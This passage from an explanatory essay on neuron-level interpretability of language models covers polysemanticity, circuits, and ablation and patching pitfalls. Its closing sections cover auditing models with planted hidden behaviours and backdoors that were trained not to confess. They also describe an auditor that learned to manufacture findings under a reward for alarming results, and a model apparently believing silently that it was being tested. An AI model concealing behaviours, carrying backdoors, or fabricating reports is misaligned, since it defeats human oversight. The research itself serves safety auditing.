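where g and u are two different weighted sums of the same input, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. With g = 3, the activation is 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. With g = −3, its size is only about 0.3 either way. So g acts as a gate that decides whether the neuron responds strongly, and the sign of u then decides the pole.

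Counting each pole separately makes neurons look more specialized. A neuron that detected Colorado at one pole and commas at the other would count as two successes. If each pole had a 90% chance of detecting mainly one thing, and these chances were independent, both poles would do so in only 81% of neurons.

The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron in the essay responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activations for these are 10, 4 and 3. A threshold of 5 would count only the Titanic, while a threshold of 2 would count all three, and someone would have to decide whether they are variations on one concept or three separate concepts. Closely related idioms in two languages raise the same question. Cammarata acknowledges these problems and regards the percentage as a rough guide. He thinks the reason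 things share a neuron matters more.

For the same reason, the 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project, even by its most generous measure, found interpretable in 2023. DeepTech深科技 points out that the models, tools and criteria all differ.

In a second Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to rely less on human judgments of which inputs are related. For each strong activation of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". If "Denver" and "Rocky Mountains" activate a neuron through similar earlier neurons and affect similar later ones, they belong to the same mode, whether or not a person would consider them related.

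Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues did find some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic. Connections are a firmer basis for counting modes than resemblance, but researchers still have to choose how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

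### How many neurons a prediction needs

Without having to interpret any neurons, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations to zero at every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which are also the ones researchers can describe best. This makes a list of top activating examples less misleading than it would be if weak activations had most of the influence.

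The figure needs qualification because the model is a mixture of experts. Its MLPs consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One shared expert processes every token, and the test left it unchanged. In the experts the router chose, the test kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted again with the shared expert included. By Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons compete in a single ranking, it needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

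The same study measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each has to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rises steeply. It also rises in the three other families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token:

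| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Based on these numbers, accounting for a whole prediction requires examining many more neurons in a larger model, though the neurons themselves are not necessarily harder to describe.

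The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If it sends an expert only text about geography, a neuron in that expert can appear to detect Colorado only because the expert never receives recipes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the text. The group hasn't yet checked the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

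A single decision takes far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. In work first released a year before the Goodfire study, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything fixed) / (score of the full model − score with everything fixed)

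The score measures how much more strongly the model predicts the correct verb than the incorrect one. If "are" is correct and the score is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit, and 0 for the model with everything fixed, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on four kinds of sentence. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller than those made of neurons.

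Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they represented neurons by the MLP's output, after its final weights have mixed the neurons together, instead of by the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations. The usual method for estimating each neuron's effect is also noisy in deep models, and replacing it closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

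The study also found small groups of neurons involved in getting from a city to its state in questions like the one about Dallas, and changing them changed the model's answer. But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret, because two hundred neurons could control the verb even if each also had several unrelated functions in other sentences.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

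Tigges and colleagues tested readability more directly. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it. Using only that description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because someone told only that a neuron detects "places in America" could usually pick out a passage about Colorado.

In a harder test, the language model had to predict the activation at each token where the neuron was strongly active. When the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions, they undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

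DeepTech深科技 reports a test from Cammarata's essay that comes closer to distinguishing correct descriptions from roughly correct ones. For each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, an agent wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and others that were similar in meaning but should not. Among the descriptions that could be evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts that were not.

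A description that lists three unrelated triggers can predict a neuron perfectly, so these tests don't depend on the neuron responding to only one thing. The results depend on the texts used, however. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, for new patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, or for attempts to get round its safety training. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text could behave differently on such inputs, just as BERT neurons seemed to mean different things in different datasets.

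### Describing a neuron by what it adds

All these descriptions start from what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what it contributes to the output. They explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tries neurons out on safety tasks, that a neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Even if the inputs vary widely, the neuron can only change how much of that vector it adds or subtracts.

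A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, which fits the program's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the Gospel's author. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs, and an automatic description based on its activating examples doesn't mention John.

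The sign of the activation matters here too. Suppose one number in the stream is the score for "John", and this neuron's fixed list has −1 in that place. An activation of −3 then adds 3 to the score. This neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so someone who ranked inputs by their highest activation would miss the inputs that matter.

To find out what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, which translates directions in the stream into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

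Some of this unity follows from the design, since a neuron can only add a single direction, with either sign. The finding is that this direction usually corresponds to one readable concept rather than an arbitrary mixture. But whether a neuron does one thing depends on what counts as a concept. The two prompts refer to different Johns, so the neuron does one thing if the concept is the word "John" and two if it is the person. The lens also biases the result towards the word, because it expresses every direction in single tokens.

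### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected in October, before the technical results appeared in November. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

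The November experiments partly answer Potts, since they replace a hunch with measurements, at least for a few open models, but they don't answer Hilton. Two neighbouring layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million pairs of neurons between them, and describing every neuron still wouldn't show which pairs matter or how they work together. Cammarata told the magazine that his news is not a full solution and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

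Both sides could be partly right about superposition if it occurs in one part of a transformer but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity. The need for it is much greater in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 MLP neurons all write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers.

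Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference. Suppose that reading a feature picks up an error of 0.1, positive or negative at random, from each of 100 other active features. The errors partly cancel, but their typical total is 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the feature itself. She doubts that correcting such errors would be worth the network's capacity.

Her remaining reason is a measurement from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which she co-authored with Bushnaq, Braun and others. The study split a model's weights into separate parts and found that fewer parts were in use in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, we would expect more parts than neurons.

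One objection is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap suggest how this could work without neurons that represent arbitrary mixtures of concepts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A hundred such neurons can form 4,950 pairs, so combinations can greatly outnumber neurons. The network has more features than neurons, and so uses superposition, if every fact counts as a feature, but it may not if only the concepts count.

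Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, disagree that neurons are clean and describe each one as contributing to several features, depending on the context. They also note that even if Linsefors were right, many neurons would still be connected by accident. One neuron affects a later one through the stream, and the strength of this connection depends on how much the first neuron's output direction overlaps with the second one's input weights. Many of these overlap because there are hundreds of thousands of neurons and only a few thousand dimensions.

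Suppose the "John" neuron adds (0.6, 0.8) to a two-number stream, and a later neuron that detects recipes has the input weights (1, 0), so the connection between them has a strength of 0.6. If the name John and recipes never occur together, this connection does nothing, even though someone reading the weights might conclude that the name helps the model recognize recipes. Anthropic researchers found many such connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens.

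## Testing a description beyond its examples

Suppose someone reads a neuron's activating examples and describes it as a detector of Spanish text. If the description is right, it should predict which new passages activate the neuron, including passages from other datasets. A neuron that responds to accented letters would look like a Spanish detector in a dataset of Spanish and English, but not in one that also included French. The description should also predict what happens when researchers change the neuron. For example, switching it off might make the model worse at naming the language of a Spanish passage.

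A description can pass one of these tests and fail another. Descriptions of BERT's neurons failed when the dataset changed, and removing the "sentiment neuron" hardly affected how the network classified sentiment. Tests that change the network are the most informative, but their results are easy to misread.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Besides ablation, researchers use patching and steering. Patching replaces an activation with the one the same part of the network has on a different input. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

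Ablation checks whether the network needs a part on the inputs tested. Méloux and colleagues use a tiny network to show how ablation can mislead. The input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1.

| Change to the network | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
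| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output could return A alone or B alone, since the two are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, and so does the same test on B. This is a form of patching, because 1 is the value A has on the other input. Only a description that includes both neurons predicts the output in every row.

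Large networks can have many such backup routes. Shone and Dunlap, for example, could usually disrupt a fact only by changing many neurons. The right interventions are obvious in the tiny network, but in a large one the backup routes can depend on the context, and Méloux and colleagues regard finding the right interventions there as an open problem.

A large effect on the output can also be misleading. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on it as a constant. Setting the activation to 0 could ruin the output, even though the neuron carries almost no information about the input. Fixing the activation at its average of 10 avoids this.

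Patching shows that the difference between two activations can change the output. But the activations for "Dallas" and "San Francisco" differ in more than which state the city is in, so researchers often replace only the part along one direction. This can produce activations that never occur when the network runs normally.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for Spanish and −1 for English, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and the network's output depends only on it, so the language has no effect. A researcher takes the Spanish activation, (1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of the English activation, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). Because the second number has changed, the output changes too, and the researcher may conclude that the network uses the language. The researcher could catch this mistake by checking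 whether ordinary inputs ever produce activations like (0, −1).

Steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but the network may not normally use that direction. A strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues made this comparison in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 language models with backdoors, hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. They tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used for a backdoor probe. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who only suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's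 written answers.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is a useful baseline for claims about what training has produced. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

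Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of error in a BERT with random weights, where some activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results. It doesn't help when a probe does much better than guessing because random layers preserve information that was already in the words. For these cases, Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on many networks with random weights and calculate

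p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. They applied this test to probes for three properties, each time with 100 random networks:

| Property | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (BERT) | Every layer much better | No layer reliably better |
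| Part of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers reliably better |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | Much better, even before the first layer | Reliably better by the last layers |

BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because the comparison measures only what training added. A word like "the" is enough to identify its own part of speech, and random layers preserve this information. In the test on locations, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did somewhat better.

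In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on activating examples. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples had activated the feature.

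In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and the description scores fell to nearly chance. The scores can therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but they often can't show whether structure came from training or was already in the text.

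The layer that stored cats, cars and bridges in two numbers helps explain this. Multiplying its output by a random table of weights turns the three directions into three new ones, but usually only one is still active at a time. An autoencoder can find the new directions, and each will have a clear description even though the random weights were never trained. Text has a similar structure, because any particular word is rare. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations sparser than the layers' inputs, but left open which effect matters more.

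Better measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. H is 0 for a feature that responds only to "Monday" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight different words. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random copies, H was usually lower, and features did not become more complex with depth. But a high H isn't enough to show that a feature is abstract, because H was also high in the control, where the features had no consistent meaning. To count as abstract, a feature needs a good description as well as a wide spread of tokens.

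Heap and colleagues also cite two studies in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. In one-layer transformers, description scores distinguished trained from random models. In transformers trained on chess games, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure than in transformers with random weights. Heap and colleagues' own finding is therefore a strong reason not to treat a high average score as proof of learning, but it does little to show that autoencoders never find learned features.

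### Explanations as statistical estimates

Random baselines would not have helped with the neurons A and B, because several explanations fitted equally well. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its error. The total error of an explanation e is then

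L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

where D measures the difference between the two answers. If the only question about the tiny network is what it outputs for each X, then "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all have an error of 0. The researchers should report all three, with the uncertainty, and not just the one that their method happened to return. Adding questions about what happens when A or B is set to 1 leaves only "both".

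One objection is that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better ones will fix them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines, are statistical and that researchers introduced them one method at a time. Another objection is that a network carries out one particular algorithm, so there is a true explanation to discover. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from others.

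The proposal by Méloux and colleagues can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. It only requires them to report the choice, so that others can object. It also exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses and doesn't test them. The extra computation can be small. Twenty random networks can be enough to bring p just below 0.05, since its minimum is then 1/21, and some baselines only require rotating the activations of one layer.

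### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers know that a random network has learned nothing. They can also train a model to have a specific hidden behaviour and check whether an auditor finds it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

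| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little for any group of models. Tools that use activations helped on average with one group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

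Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. It called the tool too rarely, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion from it. The low success rates therefore reflect the auditor's limits as well as the tools', and a stronger auditor might learn more from the same activations.

The chat-only result is a necessary baseline, since a 50% success rate with a tool would be little evidence that the tool helped if chat alone also achieved 50%. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An auditor that never examined the model but picked ten different behaviours at random from a list of 50, with one correct answer, would succeed 20% of the time. This doesn't affect comparisons between tools, because the auditor had ten guesses with each.

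A benchmark can't measure false alarms if every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models. When they rewarded it for alarming results or for finding planted behaviours, it learned to manufacture findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and planted nothing in half of the training cases. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100. It also came to rely on controlled experiments, varying the situation and comparing the answers instead of pressing the model to confess.

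Even a low false alarm rate matters when hidden behaviours are rare. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an earlier auditor that had access to the fine-tuning data and could question the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of harmful fine-tuned models, at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 models were harmful, an auditor with these rates would flag about 56 of them and 99 harmless ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The 1% is uncertain because it comes from only five harmless models.

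Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons could help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The models had backdoors or showed emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They report that the neurons did help, and that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. A description written for the original model can therefore remain useful after fine-tuning. But this comparison won't reveal a behaviour that the original model already had.

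They also compared neurons with other methods on simpler tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream worked about as well as trained steering methods.

Descriptions of whole activations have also helped auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. Auditors with these descriptions outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to its training data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction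 but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers used other methods to check important findings, such as that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

Planted behaviours are easier to study than natural ones because researchers know which inputs trigger them. For an ordinary model, the choice of test inputs limits how well researchers can verify any description.

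In a post responding to Goodfire's results on neurons, testingthewaters argues that the strength of a result depends on the texts it is based on. This research originally aimed, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, and explaining familiar text does little to help with that. The post proposes testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

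The post suggests harder inputs, including "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and documents that developers emphasize in training, such as system prompts and constitutions. It reports no experiments, so it gives reasons to doubt that Goodfire's results generalize without showing that they fail to.

According to Tigges and colleagues, a neuron's strong activations, those in the top or bottom 3%, account for most of its effect. These percentages depend on the text. An unusual input could push a neuron into this range because of something that never appears in the texts used to describe the neuron.

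Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s + 5t), where s is 1 for Spanish text and t is 1 when a secret phrase appears. In a dataset without the phrase, t is always 0, so the description "detects Spanish" predicts every activation perfectly. Ablating the neuron on this dataset reveals only its effect on Spanish text. Testing on another dataset doesn't help unless it contains the phrase.

The weight of 5 is there whether or not anyone tests the phrase, which is one reason to inspect weights directly. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports one experiment in which a language model judged other models one at a time. It flagged 2 of the 17 models with backdoors and none of the 21 clean ones. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. In another study, auditors that could run the models as well as read their weights did much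 better. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models in which researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons in the last MLP, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%.

Reading weights is also difficult because language models contain many accidental connections that, like the weight for the secret phrase, have no effect on ordinary text. To distinguish that weight from an accidental connection, an auditor has to work out which input would activate it and then try that input.
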